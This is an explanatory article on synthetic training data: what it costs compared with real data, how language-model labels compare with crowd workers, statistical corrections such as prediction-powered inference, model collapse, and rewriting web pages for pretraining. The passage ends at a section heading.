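# Synthetic training data: what it saves, how it is used to test models, and when it causes model collapse

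## What synthetic data is and which costs it replaces

Synthetic data is data produced by a simulator or a model, whereas real data is recorded from the world or written and labeled by people. Examples include a generated picture of a kitchen that nobody built, a table of invented patients, and a conversation in which a language model wrote both sides. The term also covers labels that a model attaches to real photographs. Developers use synthetic data to train and test machine learning models, mostly because real data is slow and expensive to get. The idea predates current AI. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed releasing synthetic census records so that researchers could study a population without seeing anyone's actual answers.

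*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) defines synthetic data as data generated with a purpose-built model or algorithm to solve a data science task. It takes this definition from a report for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The model or algorithm is called the generator. The definition includes the task because a synthetic dataset can serve one task well and another badly. For example, invented patient records that preserve the link between age and blood pressure will work for a study of blood pressure, but may be worthless for a study of a drug interaction that the generator never modelled.

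### How a model learns, and how people test it

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and training adjusts those numbers using examples. In the simplest arrangement, each example comes with a label, which is the answer the model should give. In *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect air bubbles in the liquid inside a laboratory robot's pipette tip. Each example was a photograph of the tip, labeled "bubble" or "no bubble". The model guesses the label, and a program compares the guess with the correct one and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. After training on thousands of photographs, the model should also work on ones it has never seen.

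Most of a language model's training is pretraining, the first, general stage, in which the model learns from a large corpus of text. Pretraining needs no separate labels because the next word in a text serves as the label for the words before it. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as following instructions, and a person or a program usually has to supply the answers in that dataset.

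To find out whether a model has learned anything general, developers hold back some real examples and never train on them. The share that the model gets wrong is its test error. Liu and colleagues held back 480 real photographs, and their best model misjudged two of them, a test error of 0.4%. If those 480 had been in the training set, the model could have memorised the answers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* that testing many times on the same set also makes the results less reliable, because developers keep the changes that raise the score. When a model trains on a large crawl of the web, it is hard to guarantee that the test examples were not in the training data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the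 test."

For language models the usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the text, adjusted for length. For a text of N words:

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3, as if it were picking at random among three words each time. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.041, and has a perplexity of about 1.89. A lower perplexity is better, but it does not guarantee better performance on a practical task.

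The tail of a distribution is its rare cases. In the text of Jurafsky and Martin's book, "the" makes up about 6% of the words and "polyphonic" about 0.00018%. A sample of 100,000 words drawn at those rates would contain about 6,000 instances of "the" and most likely none of "polyphonic". Air bubbles are in the tail of pipetting photographs because a competent laboratory seldom produces them, but the detector is needed precisely to find them. A model that misses most rare cases can still have a low average error if the test set contains few of them.

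### Four ways to make synthetic data

One way to make synthetic data is to build a virtual scene and render or simulate it. For *Hypersim* (Roberts, Ramapuram and colleagues, 2020), a team at Apple bought 461 indoor scenes modelled by professional artists, moved a virtual camera through them and rendered 77,400 images. A person labelled each object once in the 3D model, and software copied the label into every image that showed it. The software also recorded how far away the surface at each pixel was and how light fell on it, which people can hardly add to a photograph by hand. This method depends more on background knowledge than on collected data. Cofone and colleagues point out that a simulation of a game or of gravity can be reliable with little or no collected data, because people know the rules. A simulation of how shoppers behave has no known rules of this kind to rely on.

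A statistical model fitted to real records can generate synthetic ones. For example, a program estimates how age, diagnosis and test results are related in a table of patients, then draws new rows that follow the same pattern but don't describe real people. Image generators do something similar on a far larger scale. Liu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a real photograph of a pipette tip and asked for variations with a specified liquid colour, fill level and number of bubbles.

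A generator fitted to real records reproduces the gaps in them. Cofone and colleagues discuss a hiring algorithm at Amazon that learned to mark women down from past résumés, most of which came from men. Generating more résumés from the same records would have repeated the problem. To correct it, somebody would have had to add an assumption about what a promising woman's résumé looks like, and the synthetic data would have been only as good as that assumption.

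Language models can write training examples from scratch or rewrite existing text into a more useful form. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a small open model take on a randomly chosen persona, write that person's side of a conversation with an assistant, and finish with two candidate answers. They kept about 105,000 of these conversations. A larger model then compared each pair of answers 32 times, and the majority vote determined which answer the assistant would be trained to prefer.

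A model can also label real inputs. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory, the robot took real photographs around the clock, a classifier labelled those it could classify with high confidence, and people looked only at the borderline cases, fewer than one in ten. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation, whether those outputs are whole texts or only labels.

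These methods differ in how easily a model's output gets back into later models. A renderer follows rules that people wrote, so its images don't get worse over time, whatever happens to the vision models trained on them. A statistical model enters a feedback loop only if someone refits it to its own samples. Text from language models and pictures from image generators return most easily, because people publish them and the next web crawl collects them without anyone deciding to include them. Labels return when a model's answers are used to train its successor, but the inputs are still real. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines model collapse as the decline in generative models' performance as each new generation trains on more and more model-made data.

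### What real data costs

The first cost is that of collecting or licensing data. For text, this has been close to zero because developers scraped most of it from the public web. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that paying people to write that text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training run. Physical data has always taken money and time to collect. Liu and colleagues, for example, had to pay for a robot, which needed about ten seconds per photograph.

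Labelling is a separate cost, and often the larger one, because a person has to look at every example. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human preference judgment at about $1.30, compared with one cent for a synthetic conversation and its label.

Real examples of rare cases are harder to collect than ordinary ones. When Liu and colleagues wanted a photograph without bubbles, nearly every attempt worked. When they pipetted badly on purpose to get bubbles, about 46% of attempts worked, which doubled the time per usable photograph to about 21 seconds. A spoiled pipette tip matters little, but staging car crashes would be far more expensive. An image generator will produce an image with fifteen bubbles as easily as one with none, but it will not produce kinds of failure that nobody thought to ask for.

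Personal data brings legal, security and administrative costs, and synthetic data removes less of them than people often assume. GovTech Singapore's primer, *What is Synthetic Data?*, warns that synthetic records reduce exposure of the real ones but carry no formal guarantee of privacy on their own. Any generator that uses real records can leak them, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) treats this as a problem such methods must address. The guide recommends differential privacy, which adds measured noise so that one person's presence in the records barely changes the output, but the noise also makes the data less faithful. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) also describes companies holding back because regulators have set no clear criteria for synthetic data made from personal records.

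### The price of a usable synthetic example

Generating a candidate is only part of what a synthetic example costs. The full sum is:

cost per usable example = (cost to generate + cost to check) / share accepted + set-up cost / number of usable examples

The cost to generate is the computing time or fee for one candidate. The cost to check is the cost of deciding whether to keep it, and the verifier is the program, model or person that decides. Dividing the sum of these two costs by the share of candidates accepted includes the cost of rejected candidates in the cost of each accepted one. Set-up cost is what the developer pays once, such as for buying 3D scenes or fitting a generator, divided by the number of usable examples.

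Liu and colleagues paid $68 for 3,600 candidate images, about 1.9 cents each. They kept 3,022 of them (83.9%), so each usable image cost roughly 2.25 cents. The true cost was somewhat higher, because that figure leaves out the people who spot-checked the images and the equipment used to take the reference photographs.

Set-up matters more for Hypersim. Rendering cost about 67 cents per image. The scenes cost $6,000, or 8 cents per image, and labelling took 369 hours, or 17 seconds per image. If the team had rendered twice as many views of the same rooms, the scene cost and labelling time per image would have halved, but the rendering cost per image would not have changed.

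Generation can still cost thousands of dollars. *SAP* (2026), a method for synthesising long exchanges in which a model uses software tools, cost $0.49 per validated example, or an estimated $4,410 for about 9,000. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery by AI, concludes that when checking costs much more than generating, the capacity to check is the limit and a cheaper generator helps little.

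The share of generated candidates accepted can mislead a developer who assumes it is constant. *CoT-Factory* (2026) examines how to fill in the missing reasoning behind an AI agent's recorded actions, and a candidate passes only if it leads to the recorded action. Plain trial and error succeeded on 40.74% of first attempts. If every step had been equally hard, eight attempts would have left about 1.5% of the steps unsolved, but they left 26.27% and took 1,243 GPU hours. The failures therefore cluster in hard steps, and a developer who drops those steps gets a cheaper dataset with fewer hard examples.

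### How many real examples one synthetic example is worth

A usable synthetic example may still teach a model less than a real one, so developers can compare prices by multiplying the cost of a usable synthetic example by the number needed to match one real example. If a usable synthetic image costs 2 cents and four of them teach the model as much as one real image, replacing each real image costs 8 cents.

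That number changes with the mixture. *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training* (2022) reports how many images a detector needed, at several mixtures of real and synthetic images, to match a detector trained on 2,727 real ones. Subtraction and division give the rest:

| Real share of the mixture | Synthetic images used | Real images saved | Real images replaced per synthetic image |
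| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1,213 | 1,513 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 4,548 | 1,590 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 7,005 | 1,949 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 17,258 | 1,819 | 0.11 |

The first 1,200 or so synthetic images were worth more than a real image each. The next 3,300 together saved only 77 real ones.

Liu and colleagues' detector showed the same drop in accuracy when trained only on synthetic images. With the training set fixed at 2,240 images, it made two errors on the 480 test photographs when all the training images were real, four when three quarters were synthetic, and about 72 when all were synthetic. The comparison does not include a detector trained on only the 560 real images in the mixed set, so it is unclear how much the synthetic images contributed to the good result at three quarters.

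In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) estimated how many synthetic text examples it takes to match human ones. They had a language model write questions and claims about given passages, trained models on the result, and estimated how many more synthetic examples would match the gain from adding 200 human ones. On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it would take around 17,000, or about 85 synthetic examples for each human one. The median estimate was about 185 to one on FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories, and close to one to one on the fact-checking set FEVER. These figures are extrapolated from fitted curves and are very uncertain, but they show that the price ratio alone doesn't determine which kind of data is the better buy. At Banerjee and colleagues' price ratio of roughly 130 to 1, which comes from a different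 task, synthetic examples would be the better buy on WANLI and human ones on FairyTaleQA.

Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on synthetic and human data, which avoided having to estimate how many synthetic examples replace a human one. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget up to $1,000, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which performance leveled off or fell. $13,000 of human data beat the best synthetic result on two of three models for helpfulness, but on none for summarization. Mixing the two kinds did not help, which seems to conflict with Ashok and May's finding that 125 human examples among 5,000 reliably improve a model. Different scoring methods may explain part of the discrepancy, since Ashok and May scored answers against human-written ones, while Banerjee and colleagues had a language model pick the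 better response. By either measure, once performance levels off, another synthetic example replaces no human ones and is not worth buying even at one cent.

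## Labelling text with a language model instead of crowd workers

When a language model labels real texts, only the labels are synthetic. Researchers can easily compare the model with people by giving both the same texts and instructions, then measuring their errors and cost. Before 2023, a social scientist who needed thousands of labelled texts often asked trained assistants to label a small set carefully and paid crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to label the rest.

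*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT could replace crowd workers in labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media sites decide what users may post. The tasks were to decide whether a text was relevant, which of six topics it covered, its position on a US internet law, whether it presented content moderation as a problem or a solution, and which of fourteen policy angles it used. Trained political science students supplied the reference labels. Crowd workers with good approval records and gpt-3.5-turbo then labelled the texts using the same instructions.

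On average, ChatGPT matched the reference labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd price. But ChatGPT could beat the crowd workers without being very accurate. It got between 59% and 83% of the relevance labels right, even though the task had only two possible answers and the score left out the hardest texts by counting only those on which two trained students had agreed. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for the two students. This consistency doesn't show that the labels were right, because a model can repeat its mistakes.

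### Prices and quality in 2026

Model labels have become much cheaper since then. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, took 3,962 tweets from the Gilardi study and had eight newer models, mostly small and cheap, produce 963,151 labels for about $152. They saved part of the money by putting many tweets into one request, so they paid for the instructions once per request instead of once per tweet. With 100 tweets per request, six of the eight models lost less than two points of accuracy. With much larger batches, two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points.

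The price of human labelling varies with the task. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers to mark what German restaurant reviews praised or criticised. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several.

| Labeller | Task | Cost per item | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
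| One crowd worker, 2023 | Tweets and news articles | about $0.09 | Gilardi and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Tweets and news articles | under $0.003 | Gilardi and colleagues |
| Eight models, average | Tweets | about $0.00016 | Pipal and colleagues |
| Three crowd workers | Restaurant reviews | £0.41 | Donhauser and colleagues |
| Self-hosted open model | Restaurant reviews | at most $0.0025 | Donhauser and colleagues |
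| GPT-5.2 Pro | Restaurant reviews | about $0.36 | Donhauser and colleagues |
| Crowd worker | Meaning of "they" | $0.41 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| Local student | Meaning of "they" | $0.69 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |

The choice of model can affect the cost of labelling more than the choice between a model and a person. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimates prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label. At the top price, finding the dictionary form of every word in a 100-million-word corpus would cost $28 million.

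Donhauser and colleagues also tested how well the labels worked as training data. Crowd workers, students, a 27-billion-parameter open model and an expert each labelled the same 1,000 sentences. The team trained models on each set and scored them against labels that two experts had agreed on for 924 other sentences. When the task was only to name the aspect of the restaurant and the sentiment, a fine-tuned Llama model scored between 84.9 and 86.4 out of 100, whoever had labelled its training data. When it also had to mark the exact phrase, it scored 71.5 with the expert's labels, 69.3 with the students', 66.2 with the open model's and 65.5 with the crowd workers'. On this evidence, a cheap model can replace crowd workers without lowering scores, but an expert is still worth paying for on harder tasks. The expert revised existing labels, which took several hours, so the cost of expert labels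 made from scratch remains unclear.

Newer models do even better in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). It compares labels from 13 models, 165 crowd workers and the three PhD students trained in political science who wrote the paper, using 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with them much less. Models and people also tended to disagree on the same texts, and clearer instructions raised agreement for both. Some texts have more than one defensible label, so a disagreement with a person doesn't always mean the model is wrong.

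### Errors that do not average out

Even an accurate model can bias results that rely on many of its labels. Suppose 4% of the texts in a collection are sarcastic complaints and the model labels them all as praise. Its estimate of the share of complaints will be about four points too low, whether it labels a thousand texts or a million. Labelling more texts reduces random error but not this bias, because a model that misreads one sarcastic complaint will probably misread the next. A second model trained on those labels will learn the same mistake.

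An obvious remedy is to ask several models and take the majority label. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority label of 100 people. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to count how many independent votes a panel is worth:

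effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models, and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. The nine models had a φ of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

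The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member on 71.8%. In a simulation in which the models had the same individual error rates but voted independently, the panel reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli grouped the items by how much the 100 people had disagreed, to check whether ambiguity explained the shortfall, as Nakamura and colleagues' results might suggest. It explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups.

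The same thing happens with newer models and other tasks. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Using more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated.

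This limits the usefulness of a cheap quality check that Nakamura and colleagues recommend, sending people the texts on which models disagree. Those texts are a good place to look for unclear instructions. However, when all nine of Kohli's models gave the same label, they were wrong about 9% of the time, and a person who checks only disagreements will never see those errors.

### How wrong labels become wrong findings

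Researchers often label texts to compare groups, and a small error that affects one group more than the other can create a false difference. Suppose 30% of the sentences in each of two parties' manifestos are about the economy, but one party's style leads the model to label 35% of its sentences that way. With 200 sentences per party, the false gap of five points is about the size of the random error and usually won't be statistically significant. With 10,000 sentences per party, the gap is more than seven times the random error and will almost certainly be significant. Cheap labels make such large samples much more common.

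Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often replacing human labels with a language model's labels changes the conclusion of a hypothesis test. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones, once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels.

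The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels, for example, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Even accurate labels could mislead. On one task, some labels scored 93% against the human ones and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. A researcher who wanted a false positive could have produced one for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference by choosing among the models and prompts.

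These rates probably overstate the danger for a careful researcher today. The study treats the result from human labels as the truth, but that result is also an estimate. Conclusions flipped most often when the human-label result was close to the conventional significance threshold, where a fresh set of human labels might have flipped them too. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier. However, random labels led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance. Nakamura and colleagues' newer models agree well with people, but high agreement on individual texts does not rule out a small error concentrated in one group.

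### Correcting the total with a random sample

The remedy is to have people label a random sample and use it to measure the model's error. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set it out for averages, quantiles and regressions. For an average, such as the share of texts that are complaints, it works as follows:

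1. The model labels all N texts, with 1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else.
2. A program draws n of the texts at random, and people label them without seeing the model's answers.
3. The researcher averages the model's labels over all N texts.
4. For each text in the sample, the researcher subtracts the model's label from the human one, and then averages these differences.
5. The estimate is the sum of the two averages.

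estimate = mean model label on all texts + mean (human label − model label) on the sample

The sample is random, so the model's average error on it is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all the texts, and adding the difference cancels the error. The researcher doesn't need to know why the model errs, or to assume that its errors are independent. But the model has to be fixed beforehand. If the researcher adjusts the prompt until the model does well on the sample, the sample will understate the error on the rest. The 95% confidence interval is

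estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

Since N is usually much larger than n, the first term dominates, and it is small when the model is usually right.

In an example with invented prices, a company wants to know what share of its 100,000 customer messages are complaints. Crowd workers would label them all for $0.10 each, or $10,000. A model would label them for $0.003 each, or $300, and experts would check a random 2,000 for $1 each, or $2,000. Checking makes up 87% of the $2,300 total, so switching to a cheaper model would save at most $300 more.

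Suppose the model labels 30% of the messages as complaints. In the sample, the experts find 140 complaints that the model missed and reject 60 that it marked. The mean difference is (140 − 60) / 2,000, or 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 34%, with an interval of ±1.4 points. Without the correction, the company would have reported 30% ± 0.3 points, a narrower interval around a wrong estimate. If it had spent the whole $2,300 on expert labels alone, the interval would have been ±1.9 points.

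The $2,300 buys a reliable estimate of the share of complaints, but unlike the $10,000, it doesn't improve the individual labels, about one in ten of which are still wrong. A developer who wants to train a classifier on the messages can use the sample to estimate the error rate, but still has to fix the wrong labels or accept them.

### How much human labelling a model saves

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb that using a model's labels reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the complaints example, the model agrees with the experts on 90% of the messages, but R² is only about 0.60, so the number of expert labels needed for an equally precise estimate falls by about 60%, not 90%.

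The saving is smaller for rare categories. If a category covers 1% of texts, and a model catches 90% of those cases and wrongly marks 1% of the others, the model labels about 99% of texts correctly. But Chen and colleagues' formulas give an R² of only about 0.42, because more than half of the texts it marks are false alarms. A random sample of 2,000 texts would contain only about 20 real cases.

When the model is poor, the plain method can give a wider interval than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, estimated from the data, that sets how much the model's labels count. At a weight of zero, only the human labels are used. Newer methods also have people check more of the texts the model is unsure about, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes. They then weight each checked text by one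 divided by its chance of selection, because otherwise the uncertain texts would count too heavily and bias the estimate again.

Baumann and colleagues' results are less encouraging about corrections in practice. They tested two related methods, which brought false positives down to about the intended 5%. But the corrected tests also missed many more real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than when the researchers simply pooled human and model labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels without a model gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. This seems to conflict with *PPI++*, which shows that adding a model's labels should never widen the interval, possibly because the mathematical results describe large samples, while Baumann and colleagues used between 25 and 1,000 human labels and different corrections. A researcher who can afford a few hundred human labels should probably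 also analyse them on their own to see whether the model adds anything.

All these methods also define the right answer as the human label. Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have no single right answer, in which case the correction only moves the estimate towards one expert's reading. They suggest reporting a range that covers the defensible readings. This matters most for concepts such as ideology, and much less for whether a message is a complaint.

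### Labels reused over several rounds

A model's labelling error stays the same size if the model labels the texts only once, but it can grow if another model trains on those labels, produces new labels for the next model, and so on. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies how this affects an early step in many analyses, in which a program ranks thousands of variables by how closely each is related to the label and keeps only the top few. When the labels come from earlier models, the program ranks the variables by their relation to those models' answers, so it can discard variables that matter for the real outcome. Zhang and Chen call this screening collapse. It can happen before anyone trains the final model, and later training can't recover the discarded variables.

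In the simplest case, the variables are unrelated to each other, and each model trains only on a new batch of labels from the previous model. If each batch has r examples and there are more variables (p) than examples, the average strength of the original signal is multiplied by r/p every round. With 50 examples and 100 variables, it halves each round, leaving about 3% after five rounds. If the labels contain no added noise, the choice of variables eventually becomes random. A program that keeps 40 of 4,000 variables would then lose 99% of the signal on average.

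Zhang and Chen also tested this on a public dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression variables, using a simple statistical model as the labeller and three ways of ranking the variables. Over the rounds, the selected variables overlapped less and less with those selected using real labels. Predictions got worse even when the final model was trained on real labels, so the damage came from the choice of variables.

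They tried two remedies. One used real labels for half of the observations in every round. The other kept all the earlier data, including the original real labels, and added each new batch to it. Both did better than discarding the old data. Keeping everything gave the lowest error when the final model trained on the same mixture of labels, although one of the three ranking methods remained less stable. Neither remedy is guaranteed to work. When variables are correlated, the loop can rank an irrelevant variable above a relevant one, and if the ranking is still wrong after the old data is added back, collecting more labels from the same loop will not correct it.

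## Rewriting web pages to train language models

The labelling studies started with texts that people had written, but pretraining uses so much text that developers worry about running out. They count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that training sets would be about as large as this stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

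Good text is scarcer than text in general. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, about 6% of Epoch AI's estimate. But Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that existing datasets already cover most of the web that a crawler can reach. Developers now put more work into choosing and improving pages than into finding new ones.

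### What human text costs

Kandpal and Raffel estimate that hiring people to write the missing text would cost far more than the training itself, and Fortune (2024) reported that Epoch AI also thinks it unlikely to be economical. Existing books are cheaper, but their prices vary widely. Microsoft offered $5,000 for a three-year licence to train on a HarperCollins title, half of it for the author, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*. An executive at the publisher Packt complained of offers of about $10 a book for a permanent licence, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. If a book has 130,000 tokens, these prices come to about $38,000 and $77 per million tokens. The $3,000 a title in Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement is compensation for the use of pirated copies, not a licence price for training, as Publishers Weekly reported.

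Buying a printed book and scanning it avoids the need for a licence, at least under one US ruling. In 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic's use of books it had bought was fair use, partly because each scan replaced a paper copy, which the company destroyed. Anthropic had bought millions of books to scan, spending tens of millions of dollars in about a year, according to TMTPost. Books printed before 2022 are also useful because they contain no AI text, unlike new web crawls.

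In 2026, used booksellers noticed a surge in orders from buyers with names such as Blue Finch Project, who bought dozens or hundreds of obscure books on unrelated subjects and did not haggle, according to Dow Jones' *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind*. One seller hid location trackers in two books and followed one to the address of a large book-scanning business. 404 Media followed another to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut up and scan books (*We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*). Sellers were still reporting mass orders in December, mostly from buyers they could not identify, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026). The database company ISBNdb had a page advertising bulk book purchases for AI training, but after 404 Media's coverage it said publicly that the page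 was a market test and that it had never bought or sold a book.

A million books contain about 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Trinity Large trained on, so books alone cannot fill the gap. Because developers already have trillions of tokens of badly written web pages, many now use a language model to rewrite those pages.

### Articles, questions and textbooks from one generator

The most systematic test of this is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and Virginia Tech. The researchers trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on up to 200 billion tokens. Their real data was unfiltered English text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For the main experiments, they generated three kinds of synthetic text with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion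 parameters.

For the first, the generator rewrote a web page as a full Wikipedia-style article. For the second, it turned the page into a list of questions and answers. The source pages were at most 2,000 tokens long, and the rewrites averaged about 550. One source was a shop's page for a Porsche intercooler, with menu fragments and clipped sales phrases. The article version reads like a short encyclopedia entry. The question version contains errors, such as giving "100% more cooling area than the stock unit" as the cooling area of the stock unit. It also turns the shop's remark that the part bolts in at the stock location into a statement about where to install the bolts. The filter removed rewrites that were much too short or too long, so it would not have caught mistakes like these.

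The third kind was a textbook, which drew less on the source page. The generator read a web page and wrote an outline for a ten-chapter book. It then wrote each chapter, with exercises, from the outline alone, for one of four audiences, such as school students or experts. A chapter averaged about 450 tokens. Since the generator no longer saw the page, any fact missing from the outline had to come from what it had learned in training. One outline, about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, mistakenly lists the Gulf Coast League, a baseball league, as one of the team's two training fields.

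Kang and colleagues then made ten training sets. One contained only web text. The other nine each used only one of the three kinds of synthetic text, with three sets for each kind: one third synthetic, two thirds synthetic and entirely synthetic.

### How they measured a speed-up

Each trained model had to predict real text from 14 sources, including medical abstracts, court opinions, film subtitles and books, and from a set of Wikipedia articles. The score was the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on D tokens, Kang and colleagues fitted the curve

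loss = B / D^β + E

B and β are fitted numbers that set how quickly the loss falls as the data grows, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and checked it on runs of 200 billion, where its predictions were off by 0.41% on average. They also fitted a similar curve for the number of parameters to models with up to 2 billion, and it predicted the loss of the 3-billion-parameter models to within 0.30%.

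With one curve for each training set, they could compare how many tokens each needs to reach the same loss. If the mixture needs 100 billion and web text needs 500 billion, the mixture is five times as fast. The curves flatten as the data grows, so a large speed-up can mean only a small improvement in loss. For example, if the loss on web text were 3 + 1/D^0.3, with D in billions of tokens, going from 100 to 500 billion tokens would lower it from 3.25 to about 3.16. A mixture that reached 3.16 with 100 billion tokens would count as five times as fast, though its loss would be only about 3% lower than that of web text at the same size. The model would not be five times better, but anyone who needed the lower loss could reach it with a fifth of the tokens.

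### Why mixtures beat either ingredient

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
| --- | --- |
| One third rewritten pages | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets |
| Two thirds rewritten pages | About as good as one third |
| Rewritten pages only | No faster, and worse for larger models |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |
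| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |

In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of article-style rewrites was about 30% at every size. For question-and-answer rewrites, the best share fell from about 50% for small models and budgets towards 30% for larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% at small scales. The search included shares of 20% and 50% but none in between, so 30% is a rough estimate.

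Rewritten text helps when mixed with web pages but not by itself. Kang and colleagues looked for a reason in word counts. The rewrites had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web, and a model did badly on tokens that were common in the test texts but rare in its training data, such as stray Danish and Turkish words or a double line break. Keeping real pages in the mixture restores some of these tokens. But that can't be the whole explanation, because web text had the widest vocabulary and matched the test texts most closely, and the mixtures still beat it. The rewrites must add something that word counts don't capture, probably clearer prose.

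If so, filtering may provide part of the speed-up without a generator, because throwing out bad pages also raises the average quality. Few developers now train on unfiltered web text. Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at the company Hugging Face, compared rewriting with filtered text, which is a harder baseline. For each dataset, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and scored it on twelve benchmarks instead of by loss. The model trained on pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value scored 11.8 out of 100. When half the training text was Wikipedia-style rewrites of such pages, the score rose to 13.1. However, a model trained on DCLM, another filtered web dataset, scored 13.8 without any rewriting. Of the eight rewriting prompts they took from earlier work, only one clearly beat DCLM.

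Their own prompts did better. Rewriting pages as maths problems with worked solutions scored 15.3, and rewriting them as tables with a question scored 14.8. So the format matters at least as much as the decision to rewrite. The advantage may come partly from the tests, since many of the benchmarks consist of questions, and training on millions of questions with answers prepares a model for that format. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, which tested models on predicting ordinary text, question-and-answer rewrites were no better than articles.

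### Small generators are enough

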